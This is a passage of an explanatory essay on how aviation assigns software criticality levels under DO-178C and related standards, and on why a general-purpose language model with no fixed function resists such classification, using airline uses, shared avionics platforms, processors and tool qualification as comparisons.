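# Assigning a criticality level to a general-purpose AI model that has no fixed intended function

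## How does aviation decide how critical a piece of software is?

Safety engineers assign software a criticality level based on the harm it could contribute to. The level determines how precisely developers must specify what the software should do, how thoroughly they must test it, and who must check the work. Makers of aircraft, cars and industrial plants all use scales of criticality levels, and each scale depends on the software's intended function being defined in advance.

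A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, has no fixed function. People can use one model for many tasks its developer never specified, from drafting a letter to summarising a patient's notes, and the harm a mistake could do varies enormously between them. Engineers who want to use such a model in a safety-related system will therefore find it hard to decide which criticality level to assign it. Aviation is a good place to begin because its regulators have described their method in detail and explicitly base it on a defined function.

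For large airliners, the central US rule is section 25.1309 of the airworthiness regulations (14 CFR 25.1309). The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes an acceptable way to meet it in an advisory circular, AC 25.1309-1B, which uses the same terms as its European counterpart. Industry bodies publish more detailed guidance. SAE International's ARP4754B covers developing aircraft and their systems, and its ARP4761A covers assessing their safety. For software, the US standards body RTCA and the European organisation EUROCAE jointly publish DO-178C. A manufacturer may propose another method, but DO-178C is the main document authorities use to approve airborne software.

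### From functions to failure conditions

Before anyone writes code, engineers list what the aircraft has to do, such as control its pitch, slow itself on the runway, and tell the crew how high they are. For each function, they ask what would happen if the aircraft lost it, and what would happen if it went wrong while still appearing to work. This is called a functional hazard assessment. The FAA circular *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024) calls for it early in the design, with updates as the design develops.

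A failure condition is the effect on the aircraft, its occupants or other people when a function fails, given the phase of flight, the weather and other external conditions. For example, a wheel brake failure may go unnoticed at cruising altitude but could be disastrous on a short, wet runway.

Engineers go through the list twice, first for the functions of the whole aircraft, without considering how any system will carry them out, and then for each system once they have allocated the functions. Under ARP4761A, they next do a preliminary assessment of whether the proposed architecture could meet the safety requirements, and a final assessment of whether the finished design does. During both assessments, they also look for common causes, which are single events or mistakes that could defeat several supposedly separate protections at once.

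Classifying an effect requires judgement, and the FAA calls this part of the assessment "necessarily qualitative". Assessors consider mitigating factors, such as a second system that does the same job or a crew with the time and information to respond, and aggravating factors, such as bad weather. They must also consider combinations, since several failure conditions that are minor or major on their own can be catastrophic together.

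How critical a piece of software is does not depend on whether the law requires the equipment or on how complex the software is. The FAA notes that transponders are compulsory but may have only minor failure conditions, while autoflight systems are optional but may have catastrophic ones. A system that predicts windshear (a sudden change in wind that can push an aircraft towards the ground) may contain complex software, yet the FAA summarises its potential failures as false alerts, misleading information, or no prediction at all. An assessor can classify those three failures without reading the code because the system has one known job.

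### Five classes and their probability targets

The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes of severity. A *catastrophic* condition would cause two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane. A *hazardous* one greatly reduces safety margins, leaves the crew too overloaded or distressed to perform their tasks reliably, or causes serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people other than the flight crew. A *major* one significantly reduces safety margins or significantly increases the crew's workload, and may injure passengers. A *minor* one slightly reduces safety margins or adds some work well within the crew's abilities, such as a routine change of flight plan. The last class, *no safety effect*, covers conditions that cause only inconvenience.

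The severity class determines both how often the failure condition may occur and the software's design assurance level, from A to E, which sets the rigour of development. The limit on frequency is stricter for more severe failures. The table lists the FAA's probability targets, the corresponding levels, and the number of objectives that DO-178C attaches to each level. For an objective "with independence", someone other than the author must verify the work.

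| Failure condition | Allowed average probability per flight hour | Level | DO-178C objectives | Of these, with independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | On the order of 10⁻³ or less, for reference only | D | 26 | 2 |
| No safety effect | No requirement | E | 0 | 0 |

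The probability is an average over the life of the whole fleet. Engineers predict how many times the failure condition will occur on all airplanes of the type, then divide by the total hours those airplanes will fly. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 airplanes and each flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years. The fleet accumulates 90 million hours. At exactly 10⁻⁹ per hour, the expected number of occurrences of a given catastrophic failure condition is 0.09. This fits the FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable", which is that nobody anticipates the condition will occur during the operational life of the type.

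The figure of 10⁻⁹ looks more scientific than its history. As the FAA recounts, it goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶. They estimated roughly that a tenth of those accidents came from hazards in the design of systems, so the target for all such hazards together became 10⁻⁷. Checking that total by analysing every hazard turned out to be impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions arising from its systems, and shared the budget equally among them:

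10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The 10⁻⁹ figure has survived because the FAA judges that service experience has shown the resulting level of safety to be acceptable. But a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen, and no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable it is calculated to be. This last principle dates back at least to *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the predecessor of the present circular, in which the FAA told designers to assume that any single component might fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability".

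### What a level demands of the software

Under DO-178C, developers show that they have met a set of objectives, and the authority can inspect the evidence. Developers choose their own methods and programming practices, within plans they must write and then follow. Much of the work is linking documents to one another.

Developers first state what the software must do in high-level requirements, which come from the system the software will serve. They refine these into low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. They also maintain traceability, meaning documented links in both directions between each requirement, the lines of code that implement it, the tests that check it and the test results. A reviewer can follow the links forwards to find requirements that nobody implemented or tested, and backwards to find code that serves no requirement. The backward check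 matters because DO-178C requires developers to provide evidence that the program has its intended functionality and confidence that it has no unintended functionality.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Higher criticality levels require more thorough coverage. For example, suppose the software should sound an alarm if the aircraft is below 500 feet *and* the landing gear is up.

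- At Level C, the tests must execute every statement. A single test with the aircraft low and the gear up does this, since it reaches the line that sounds the alarm.
- At Level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. A second test, high up with the gear down, is enough.
- At Level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes three tests: low with gear up (alarm), high with gear up (no alarm), and low with gear down (no alarm).

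If a programmer mistakenly wrote "or" instead of "and", the two tests that satisfy Level B would miss the error, because the alarm would sound in one test and stay silent in the other with either version. The three tests for Level A would catch it. Engineers call the Level A criterion modified condition/decision coverage. It requires at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* independent conditions, whereas testing every combination would require 2ⁿ. Level D has no structural coverage objective.

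The counts in the table understate some differences between levels. Level B has two fewer objectives than Level A, but the number that require an independent check falls from 30 to 18. The total drops most between Levels C and D. At Level D, most of the checks on the code itself are no longer required, and developers mainly have to show that the software meets its high-level requirements. DO-178C has no objectives for Level E.

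### Why software has a level and no failure rate

Engineers can watch a thousand pumps or relays, count the failures and estimate a failure rate. From the rates of the parts, they can calculate the probability that a whole system fails. Software does not wear out as these parts do. It misbehaves because somebody made a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code, and that mistake is present from the first flight, even if the inputs that expose it come much later. Because two copies of a program contain the same mistake, engineers cannot multiply their failure probabilities to get a much smaller one, as they can with redundant hardware.

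Testing cannot supply the missing number either, because one computer would have to run for about 114,000 years just to accumulate a billion hours of operation. The FAA still accepts exhaustive tests and direct inspection as a way of finding errors in simple systems. For integrated systems with complex functions, it recognises that exhaustive testing may be impossible, because nobody can determine all the system's states, or impractical, because there are too many tests to run.

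Aviation instead uses development assurance, which the FAA defines as all the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. How rigorous those actions must be depends on the severity of what could happen if the system malfunctioned or stopped. In the table, the probability target applies to failures that engineers can treat statistically, and the level applies to development mistakes, which they cannot treat that way. Nobody derives a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ from a program having met 71 objectives. Engineers judge that software developed this carefully is good enough for a catastrophic failure condition, and decades of service support that judgement.

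This judgement also depends on having requirements, because each activity above, from tracing to coverage, compares the software with a statement of what it should do.

### The level of a function and the level of an item

ARP4754B distinguishes a function's level from an item's level, though people often conflate the two as the "design assurance level". A function, such as showing the crew their altitude, gets its level from the functional hazard assessment. An item is the particular software or electronic hardware that carries out the function. The software level in DO-178C is the item's level.

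In the simplest case, a software item takes the level of the function it serves, so software that could directly cause a catastrophic failure condition is Level A. If the item serves several functions, it takes the level of the most critical one. An architecture with independent safeguards may justify a lower level for the item than for the function. In each case, engineers reason from the aircraft to the function and then to the code, so they cannot determine the level from the source code alone.

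### One program with two levels

Suppose a small program converts an air pressure measurement into an altitude and displays it on a screen, but a mistake makes the altitude read 1,000 feet too high for certain inputs. The classification that follows is an illustration based on the FAA's definitions. The assessors of a real airplane might choose a different class if its other instruments would reveal the error.

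A manufacturer first installs the program in the primary flight displays, the screens from which the two pilots fly, where its function is to show the aircraft's altitude. A blank screen is manageable because the pilots see at once that it has failed and can turn to the other screen or a standby instrument. A false altitude that looks plausible is more dangerous. Both screens run the same program, so both show the same false altitude, and the pilots cannot detect the error by comparing them. On an approach in cloud, they could descend into the ground while believing they had 1,000 feet to spare. Assessors would class that outcome as catastrophic. The worst failure condition determines the software's level, so this program is Level A and must meet 71 objectives, 30 of them with independence.

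The manufacturer then installs the same program behind the moving map in the passenger cabin. It makes the same mistake, showing passengers 36,000 feet when the airplane is at 35,000, but nobody uses the map to fly the airplane. The FAA lists passenger entertainment among the systems whose failure should have no safety effect, which makes the software Level E, with no objectives to meet.

For the cabin map, the manufacturer only has to show that the equipment, whether working or broken, does not start a fire, expose passengers to high voltage or disturb systems that matter for safety. A simple qualitative evaluation is enough for ordinary installations. If the separation between systems depends on a complex mechanism, the FAA may expect a more formal analysis or a design change. A map unit that could send data back to the pilots' displays would be unlikely to qualify for the simple evaluation.

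The program is identical in the cockpit and the cabin, but its levels are at opposite ends of the scale because for each installation somebody could state what the program was for and who would rely on it.

### The intended function and the limits of approval

US law makes that statement a condition of installing any equipment. Section 25.1301, as adopted in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), requires each item of installed equipment to be "of a kind and design appropriate to its intended function". Each item must also carry a label giving its identification, function or operating limitations, and the installer must follow the limitations specified for it.

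Section 25.1309 adds a performance requirement. Under its older wording, which remains in the FAA's *Equipment systems and installations* (2022), required equipment had to perform its "intended functions under any foreseeable operating condition". In the 2024 text, equipment that the regulations require, or whose improper functioning would reduce safety, must "perform as intended" under the airplane's operating and environmental conditions. All other equipment only has to be harmless, whether it functions normally or abnormally. A cabin map is therefore allowed to fail if its failure is harmless, but the manufacturer can claim this lighter treatment only after establishing that the equipment is intended as a cabin map.

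The FAA says the rule applies to equipment and systems "as installed on the airplane", which matches how aviation authorities certify products. They issue type certificates for aircraft, engines and propellers, and approve software only as part of one of those products, even if the supplier wrote it for reuse on many aircraft. The FAA can also authorise equipment, such as a display unit, against a minimum performance standard, but whoever installs the unit must still show that it suits the airplane. A supplier that advertises a program as "DO-178C Level A" means that it has prepared the evidence an authority would want to examine once someone proposes a particular function for the program in a particular aircraft.

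## What is missing when a model has no fixed function?

Most of the engineering process depends on a stated purpose. An assessor could give the same altitude program Level A in the cockpit and Level E in the cabin because each installation had one. A company that releases a large language model cannot state a purpose in the same way, because its customers will decide what to use the model for.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) breaks the process into eight simplified steps. Bloomfield and Rushby have long worked on the assurance of critical software, and they ask how far the methods used for systems such as autopilots can apply to AI. The table follows their steps and applies their reasoning to a language model that has no chosen use yet.

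| Step | For an autopilot | For a language model with no chosen use |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the environment | The airplane, its sensors and how they fail, the weather, the crew | Unknown: perhaps a cockpit, perhaps a call centre |
| 2. State what the system must do | Hold the selected altitude within a set range | Only general aims, such as accuracy |
| 3. Analyse the hazards | The nose pitches down without a command | No list, because the hazards lie in the unknown environment |
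| 4. Set safety requirements | No single fault may cause a catastrophe | No particular hazard to guard against |
| 5. Validate the requirements | Check that they deal with every hazard | Nothing to check them against |
| 6. Specify how the system works | Logic that engineers can explain | Learned behaviour that engineers cannot explain in detail |
| 7. Build and verify it | Reviews, analysis and tests against the requirements | Tests that sample the behaviour |
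| 8. Make the safety case | An argument, with evidence, that the airplane may enter service | Incomplete without the earlier steps |

Steps 6 and 7 are hard for any system that relies on machine learning, even one that only has to find runways in camera images. Programmers write an autopilot's logic, whereas training adjusts a neural network's parameters until its outputs fit the data. Nobody can then explain in detail how the network will behave in every case.

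Steps 1 to 5 are hard for a different reason, which applies only to general-purpose models (Bloomfield and Rushby call them foundation models). Model developers intend these models as components for a wide range of applications, so they do not know the environment, the surrounding system or the people who will depend on the output. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that application developers must carry out these steps, and suggest that the model's developer should ask which general claims about the model would be most useful to application developers.

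Aviation's trouble has also been in the first five steps. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of step 7, even though the industry's verification methods are fairly elementary. They trace the failures to step 5, often combined with mistakes in steps 1 to 4 or in the organisations involved. Their example is the fatal crashes of Boeing 737s fitted with flight-control software called MCAS. The designers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in one sensor, which measures the wing's angle to the oncoming air. Checking the code further against its requirements would not have revealed that the requirements were wrong. A developer who tests a language model more and more thoroughly without knowing its use is therefore working on the step that has caused aviation the least trouble.

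Such testing still has value. Bloomfield and Rushby compare it to the quality of the metal in an aircraft component. Engineers expect good metal whatever the component is for, and they expect disciplined coding and testing of any software. But a certificate for the metal does not show whether the component has a critical function, such as holding a wing on.

### Requirements, hazards and exposure

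Without a fixed function, an assessor does not know what counts as a failure, what a failure could lead to, or how often people will be exposed to it.

Suppose a passenger writes to an airline that the crew were charming, the food was cold and a wing panel rattled throughout the flight. A language model condenses this to "praised the crew, disliked the food". That is a good summary for a catering manager, but a failure, and perhaps a serious one, for an engineer who relies on the summaries to find defects. An assessor cannot say whether the model failed without knowing which of them the summary was for.

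Developers do set general requirements for their models, such as giving true answers, but these help only to identify errors, not to class them by severity. A wrong torque value for a bolt is harmless in a short story and dangerous in a workshop. According to *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), engineers who build a system for a specific purpose, such as logistics, can identify its hazards, estimate how bad they are and derive the level of assurance it needs. If the system is little more than a generic language model with some instructions, "it is not easy to specify correctness, nor to check for it".

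Developers also cannot list all of a general-purpose model's hazards. Even aviation's hazard lists are imperfect, and engineers often add to them as a design develops. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) give the example of a fire-suppression system that engineers add to protect an electronics bay, which brings new hazards if it fails. Engineers repeat the analysis until the list stops changing, which it does because the airplane's functions stay the same while they work. With a general-purpose model, each new use can bring new functions and new hazards, long after the developer has finished.

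An open list of failure conditions also undermines the arithmetic behind aviation's probability targets. The target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition assumes that there are a hundred such conditions. If there were 10,000, the target for each would have to be 10⁻¹¹ to keep the total risk the same. Nobody knows how many there are for a general-purpose model, so nobody can calculate the target for each one.

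Exposure means how often, and in what circumstances, people depend on the function. An aircraft manufacturer can estimate how many hours its fleet will fly and how much of that time the airplanes will spend landing. A model's developer can count the model's answers but usually cannot tell which ones people will act on. Suppose a model gives a million answers a day and one in a thousand is wrong, with errors spread evenly. If one answer in a hundred supports a safety decision, about ten wrong answers a day reach such decisions. If only one answer in a million supports a safety decision, the same model with the same error rate sends a wrong answer to such a decision about once every three years.

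Not knowing the exposure affects the criticality level less than the other two gaps do, because the level depends on severity, while frequency affects the probability target. The gap still matters because severity depends on the conditions in which the failure happens, as with the failed wheel brakes, and nobody knows those conditions for a model with no fixed function.

A general-purpose model can also do harm when it works exactly as its user wishes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out that somebody could use a language model to research how to make a biological weapon, or to find computer vulnerabilities and help generate attacks. An assessor who looked only for failures would find none to classify in these cases, however severe the harm.

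### One model at an airline

An airline could license one language model and put it to four uses. The classes in the table are illustrative and based on the FAA's definitions. Levels A to E in DO-178C apply to airborne software, but the table uses them as a common scale for office, hangar and cockpit work.

| Use | What an error could do | Class | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Summarises passenger feedback | Mislead a manager about the catering | No safety effect | E |
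| (b) Drafts troubleshooting steps for mechanics, who check them against the approved manual | Send a mechanic to the wrong part and weaken the checks that should find the fault | Major | C |
| (c) Advises a crew during an engine fire | Lead the crew to shut down the healthy engine | Catastrophic | A |
| (d) Acts as an agent that can edit any maintenance record | Keep a worn-out critical part in service | Catastrophic | A |

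The class assigned to the passenger feedback use is valid only if the airline has another way to find safety reports, such as the one about the rattling panel. If the engineers start to rely on the summaries, the use has changed and the airline must reclassify it.

For the troubleshooting steps, much depends on the mechanic's check. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the FAA's European counterpart, says that an AI tool may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output (EASA, 2026). If people rely on the output in safety-related work without that check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. A mechanic who compares each step with the manual may catch a false one. But if the drafts are nearly always right, mechanics under pressure may stop opening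 the manual, and a bad instruction about the flight controls could then contribute to a catastrophe. The use would have moved from Level C towards Level A even though the model had not changed.

A crew dealing with an engine fire has little time, and on an airplane with two engines, advice that names the wrong one could leave them with no usable thrust. Assessors would count the crew's warning lights and checklist as mitigating factors, but they would need good evidence that a frightened crew would notice the conflict between the advice and the lights, and trust the lights. Without that evidence, the cautious choice is to classify the error as catastrophic.

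The record-keeping agent has no part in flying the aircraft, and its errors may take months to matter. But if it marks a turbine disc as replaced when nobody has replaced it, the airline will fly the old disc past the end of its safe life. Unlike the drafts for mechanics, this change takes effect without a person reading it first. If the airline let the agent edit only the records of cabin furnishings, the agent's class would be much lower.

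So the same model falls at both ends of the scale and at a point in the middle. In aviation, an item that serves several functions takes the level of the most critical one. Under that rule, the model would be Level A at this airline but Level E at a second airline that used it only for passenger feedback. The rule therefore classifies each airline's set of uses, and the model itself still has no level.

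The rule also requires a complete set of functions. The moving map behind a passenger's seat will only ever show a map, but the feedback tool, if it accepts free text, will also answer a mechanic's question about a hydraulic leak. That use is more critical than the one the airline considered when it assessed the tool at Level E, and the screen doesn't show the mechanic any sign of the difference.

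### A learned component with a defined function

A component that uses machine learning can still have a fixed function. Between July 2020 and May 2021, EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss flight-software company, studied a neural network that detects other aircraft by sight (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*). Nobody can trace each of the network's outputs to a line of code that a programmer wrote, but its function is clear. It could miss an aircraft, report one that is not there, or put one in the wrong place. An assessor can work out how each mistake would affect the airplane and classify it, just as for a windshear warning.

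The two organisations developed a process that begins and ends with requirements:

- Engineers decide what the network must do, then collect and label data that fit those requirements.
- They choose how to train and compare candidate networks, train them, and measure the selected one on separate test data.
- They install it on the aircraft's hardware and check that it still performs as well as it did in development.
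- They independently verify that the data were suitable and correctly used, and return to the original requirements.

EASA uses this process in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, usually known as Concept Paper Issue 02 (2024). It calls the overall aim learning assurance, which extends development assurance to errors in the learning process. Learning assurance replaces part of the work of tracing code to requirements, but requirements are still mandatory for the system as a whole.

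The first four objectives in the concept paper concern how the system will be used. The applicant must identify the people who will interact with the system, including their roles and expertise, and then the goals and tasks they will pursue with it. Next, the applicant defines the system's boundary and describes how people will operate it, including the conditions in which it should work (the operational domain) and the situations where it performs badly. For the learned component, engineers refine these conditions into a more detailed operational design domain. The safety assessment and assurance level follow from this work.

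An airline that wanted to put use (c) through the process would have to submit more than a language model. It would have to specify which pilots will consult the model, on which aircraft, in which phases of flight, what information the model will receive about the engines, and what the crew should do if the advice is late or makes no sense. These details would define an engine-fire adviser, which has a function and can therefore be assigned a level.

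Once the airline has defined the function, it can write the missing requirements and test the model against them, but it cannot choose the training data. EASA expects developers to use the operational design domain when they select, collect and prepare that data. The language model's maker trained it before this airline had considered using it for engine fires, on data chosen for other reasons. The airline has completed steps 1 to 5 but still has to carry out steps 6 and 7, with less access to the model's development than Daedalean had to that of its own network.

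### European proposals and the cap on criticality

EASA has already used its guidance in certification. In April 2022, after applicants proposed to put neural networks in aircraft systems, it issued a special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022). The condition supplements the rules for small airplanes and requires applicants to meet the relevant objectives from the first issue of the concept paper. The UK Civil Aviation Authority reproduced the condition in its own consultation. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, named runway-overrun alerting and then traffic detection as the likely first learned systems, each of which has one defined job.

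General rules are still at the proposal stage. On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which it says contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to EASA's announcement, carried by Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers supervised machine learning, in which developers train the model on examples labelled with the right answers, and unsupervised machine learning, in which the examples have no such labels. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA intends to extend the framework to generative AI later.

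The proposal keeps the same order of work as the concept paper. EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that organisations will have to define the operational domain of each AI system and show that their data represent it. Certified systems may not keep learning in service, so a developer must train any new version offline and introduce it as a controlled change. The amount of assurance EASA requires depends on the level of safety impact, as it does for conventional systems. In its September 2026 paper, EASA also advises other authorities to ask applicants for the intended function and operating limits before discussing detailed routes to approval. One of its suggested questions is "What should the system not be used for?", which the developer of a general-purpose model could answer only partly.

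NPA 2025-07 does not yet connect this framework to the existing rules for aircraft, air traffic control and other fields. EASA planned to do that in a second proposal in 2026, as AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) also reported. There was no public sign of the second proposal by early September 2026. EASA's paper for that month's conference still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal and mentioned no successor. At the end of May, the newest entry in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* concerned aerodromes. The delay may mean little, since Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* places the rulemaking in a phase that runs until 2027.

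The industry standard for AI in aviation is also unfinished. SAE International and EUROCAE are writing it jointly, and it will be numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. In June 2026, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, gave the planned publication date as the end of the year.

EASA's Issue 02 lists language models among the techniques on its roadmap but leaves them to later issues. It also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties. Developers commonly use this method in the later training of language models. The proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) released on 3 June with comments due by 12 August, adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems.

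According to mefby's personal blog *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA's proposed text limits the guidance to systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts. EASA considers artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical machine that could do any job, impossible to certify at present. It would allow off-the-shelf language models after careful evaluation and under strict limits on criticality. If this second-hand summary is right, a general-purpose model could enter aviation as a component of a system with a specific job, and the assessor would assign the criticality level to that job.

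EASA limits the criticality of a learned component even when the component has a defined function. In Issue 02, EASA says it will initially accept supervised learning only where no item in the learned part of the system needs Level A or B, so the highest level allowed is C. For unsupervised learning, the highest is Level D. EASA's reasons are that operational experience is limited and that there is no agreed way yet to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. The agency told Halldale that NPA 2025-07 also limits criticality at first.

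Designers also may not use independent safeguards to justify a lower level for an item in the learned part of a system, at least until EASA has more experience. Proposed Issue 03 may relax this. According to mefby, it could lower the required level by one for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall, but never for the most catastrophic failure conditions.

Issue 02 would not apply to the airline's use of the model for passenger feedback, which has no safety effect. The troubleshooting drafts, at Level C, would be within its limit for supervised learning, but the airline would still have to wait for EASA to cover language models. The engine-fire adviser and the record-keeping agent both need Level A, so EASA would accept neither, no matter how precisely the airline defined their functions.

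## How are components built for many uses classified?

Aircraft already contain many parts with no function of their own. An operating system runs the programs that show the pilots their altitude or hold the airplane's course, but does neither itself. A processor's designers may have made it for cars or telephone networks, without knowing which aircraft would carry it. Engineers use such operating systems and processors in Level A systems, so it is fair to ask why the lack of a function should stop them from classifying a language model.

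EASA's *AMC 20-170 Integrated modular avionics (IMA)* (2018) defines a component as a self-contained piece of hardware, software or data that "does not provide an aircraft function by itself". Methods for classifying such components differ, and some are closer than others to the situation with language models.

### Operating systems and shared computers

Older airplanes usually had a separate computer for each job, but on newer ones several programs often share a computer, an arrangement called integrated modular avionics. The shared platform consists of the hardware and an operating system, which gives each program memory and processor time and passes messages between programs. A real-time operating system must do this on schedule, because a correct altitude reading is of little use if it arrives late.

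The operating system, like any item that serves several functions, takes the level of the most critical function. If one computer runs the pilots' flight display, at Level A, and the cabin lighting, at Level D, its operating system must be Level A. The lighting program would also have to meet Level A if nothing stopped it from corrupting the display.

Engineers separate the two programs by partitioning. The operating system gives the lighting program its own area of memory, and the hardware blocks it from writing anywhere else. The operating system also gives each program a fixed slot of time, such as 10 milliseconds in every 100. If the lighting program gets stuck in a loop, it wastes only its own slot, and the display still runs in the next one. EASA calls partitioning robust if it keeps programs apart in all circumstances, including hardware failures and design errors. This is meant to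 isolate the programs as well as separate computers would, so that the lighting program can stay at Level D.

DO-297, the industry's guide to shared computers, divides the work so that different companies can do each part. The platform's developer builds and documents the shared services. Each program's developer shows that the program stays within the platform's limits. An integrator checks all the programs together, and the aircraft manufacturer installs the result. The platform's limits make up its usage domain, which EASA defines as an exhaustive list of conditions that users must respect. If the platform isolates its programs well enough, a company can add a new one without invalidating the evidence for those already there.

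Regulators took some time to find a way to approve a platform on its own. A certification manager at Honeywell said in Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) that an operating system could not get the FAA's usual equipment authorisation, because the FAA tied those authorisations to avionics functions. Under *ETSO-C153a*, EASA can now authorise a platform independently of any aircraft, for "the intended function of resource sharing".

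EASA handles the missing function by treating the sharing of the computer as a function. An assessor can list the ways sharing can fail without knowing what the programs do: a program runs late, one program overwrites another's memory, or a message never arrives. The integrator also knows every program on the computer and can identify the most critical one, whereas a language model's supplier has no complete list of the model's uses.

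### Software that suppliers write for reuse

The FAA's advisory circular *Reusable Software Components* (AC 20-148, 2004) covers operating systems, software libraries and communication protocols. The FAA still lists it as active. The supplier must state the component's intended use, software level, failure conditions, interfaces and limitations. The supplier must also say whether its evidence satisfies each objective of DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, fully, partly or not at all. The integrator must complete the objectives that are not fully satisfied.

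For example, the supplier of a mathematics library can test that its square roots are correct, but only the integrator can show that a program using the library finishes in time on the aircraft's computer. The FAA also expects that suppliers usually won't be able to trace their requirements to the aircraft system's requirements, or to check their design decisions against the system's safety assessment.

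Even the component's own requirements can be hard to complete before anyone has chosen the hardware. Huber, in *Consider FAA AC 20-148*, raised this problem for RTEMS, an open-source real-time operating system. Engineers normally specify how quickly an operation must finish, but a time limit is hard to set for software that runs on many kinds of hardware. The supplier can still specify what the operation does, and the integrator can measure how long it takes.

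The FAA first reviews a component as part of a real certification project. If the project succeeds, the FAA can issue an acceptance letter, and the next customer may not have to resubmit the component's evidence. LynuxWorks received one for its LynxOS-178 operating system, according to Aviation Week's *LynuxWorks has received an FAA*. The letter does not approve the component for any other aircraft. The next customer must still confirm that the supplier's assumptions hold, complete the remaining objectives and investigate any problems the component has had in service.

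A letter covers only one version of a component, so any change to the component invalidates the letter. The FAA's *Integrated Modular Avionics Development, Verification, Integration, and Approval Using RTCA/DO-297* (2013) applies the same rule to parts of shared platforms. EASA does not accept such letters, which do not fit its system of approvals. European applicants may reuse a supplier's evidence, but they remain responsible for showing that it suits the new aircraft.

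### Processors that their users cannot fully check

Commercial processors are a stronger precedent for language models. Their manufacturers usually did not develop them to aviation standards, and an FAA research report (2017) notes that the development data remain proprietary. The FAA's *AC 20-152A* (2022) adds that verifying every configuration of a complex device is impractical and that identifying all its potential failures is difficult. Much of this description would fit a commercial language model.

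The FAA accepts complex processors if the applicant controls how the aircraft uses them. The applicant must:

- define the functions and settings that the aircraft will use, and verify them against the hardware's intended function
- examine the manufacturer's list of known errors and deal with those that matter for this use
- identify how the functions in use could fail, and include those failures in the system's safety assessment
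- show, for Levels A and B, that the unused functions cannot compromise the ones in use.

Intel (2022) describes giving aviation customers an inventory of a processor's unused functions to help them show that these do not interfere with the rest. On a chip with several processing cores, a program on one core can subtly interfere with a program on another, delaying it by competing for the same memory. EASA's *AMC 20-193* (2022) calls the platform property that allows this an interference channel. Sharp et al. (2025) discuss using multicore chips in systems up to Level A.

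The applicant can do all this without the chip's internal design because the manufacturer publishes what each instruction should do. In 1994, users discovered that some of Intel's Pentium processors divided certain numbers incorrectly. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 should give about 1.33382, but the faulty chips gave about 1.33374. The severity of the error depended on the use, but the answer would be wrong in either a spreadsheet or an autopilot, and anyone could confirm that by arithmetic.

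Nobody can test all possible inputs to a processor either. An instruction that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸. But one short rule gives the right answer for every pair, so engineers can choose tests likely to expose errors, inspect the design or prove mathematically that the design follows the rule.

### Software tools

Engineers also use software tools that don't run on the aircraft, such as programs that generate or check code. If a tool could introduce an error, or fail to detect one, and nothing else would catch it, they must qualify the tool under the standard DO-330. The five tool qualification levels run from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A tool's level depends on what the engineers use it for and on the level of the software they are developing.

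A tool has no tool qualification level (TQL) until somebody decides how to use it. According to the table in EASA's guidance, a tool needs TQL-1 if its output becomes part of a Level A system, but only TQL-4 if the system is Level D. A tool that could at worst miss an error needs TQL-5, even for Level A. If engineers also rely on that tool to justify skipping other checks, the requirement for a Level A system rises to TQL-4.

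An airline or manufacturer could apply this method to a language model now. If a model drafts code for a flight display, engineers need not qualify the model if they fully verify its output, as with the AI tools in EASA's conference paper. Full verification here means every review and test that DO-178C requires for Level A.

If the engineers wanted to skip those checks, they would have to qualify the model at TQL-1, which would require specifying what code it should produce for each input and showing that it does. Conventional code generators translate a formal design language by fixed rules, so their developers can write such a specification. But a request to a language model in ordinary English may have many acceptable answers, and the model may produce a different one each time.

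Some outputs are easier to check than to produce. If a model writes a mathematical proof that a program meets its requirements, a checker much smaller than the model can verify each step. Engineers would then qualify the checker and could ignore how the model found the proof. They would still have to make sure the requirements were right.

### Grading a part before its use is known

In tool qualification, engineers choose a level only once they know how the tool will be used. Two standards outside aviation allow a supplier to assign a level to a component before its use is known.

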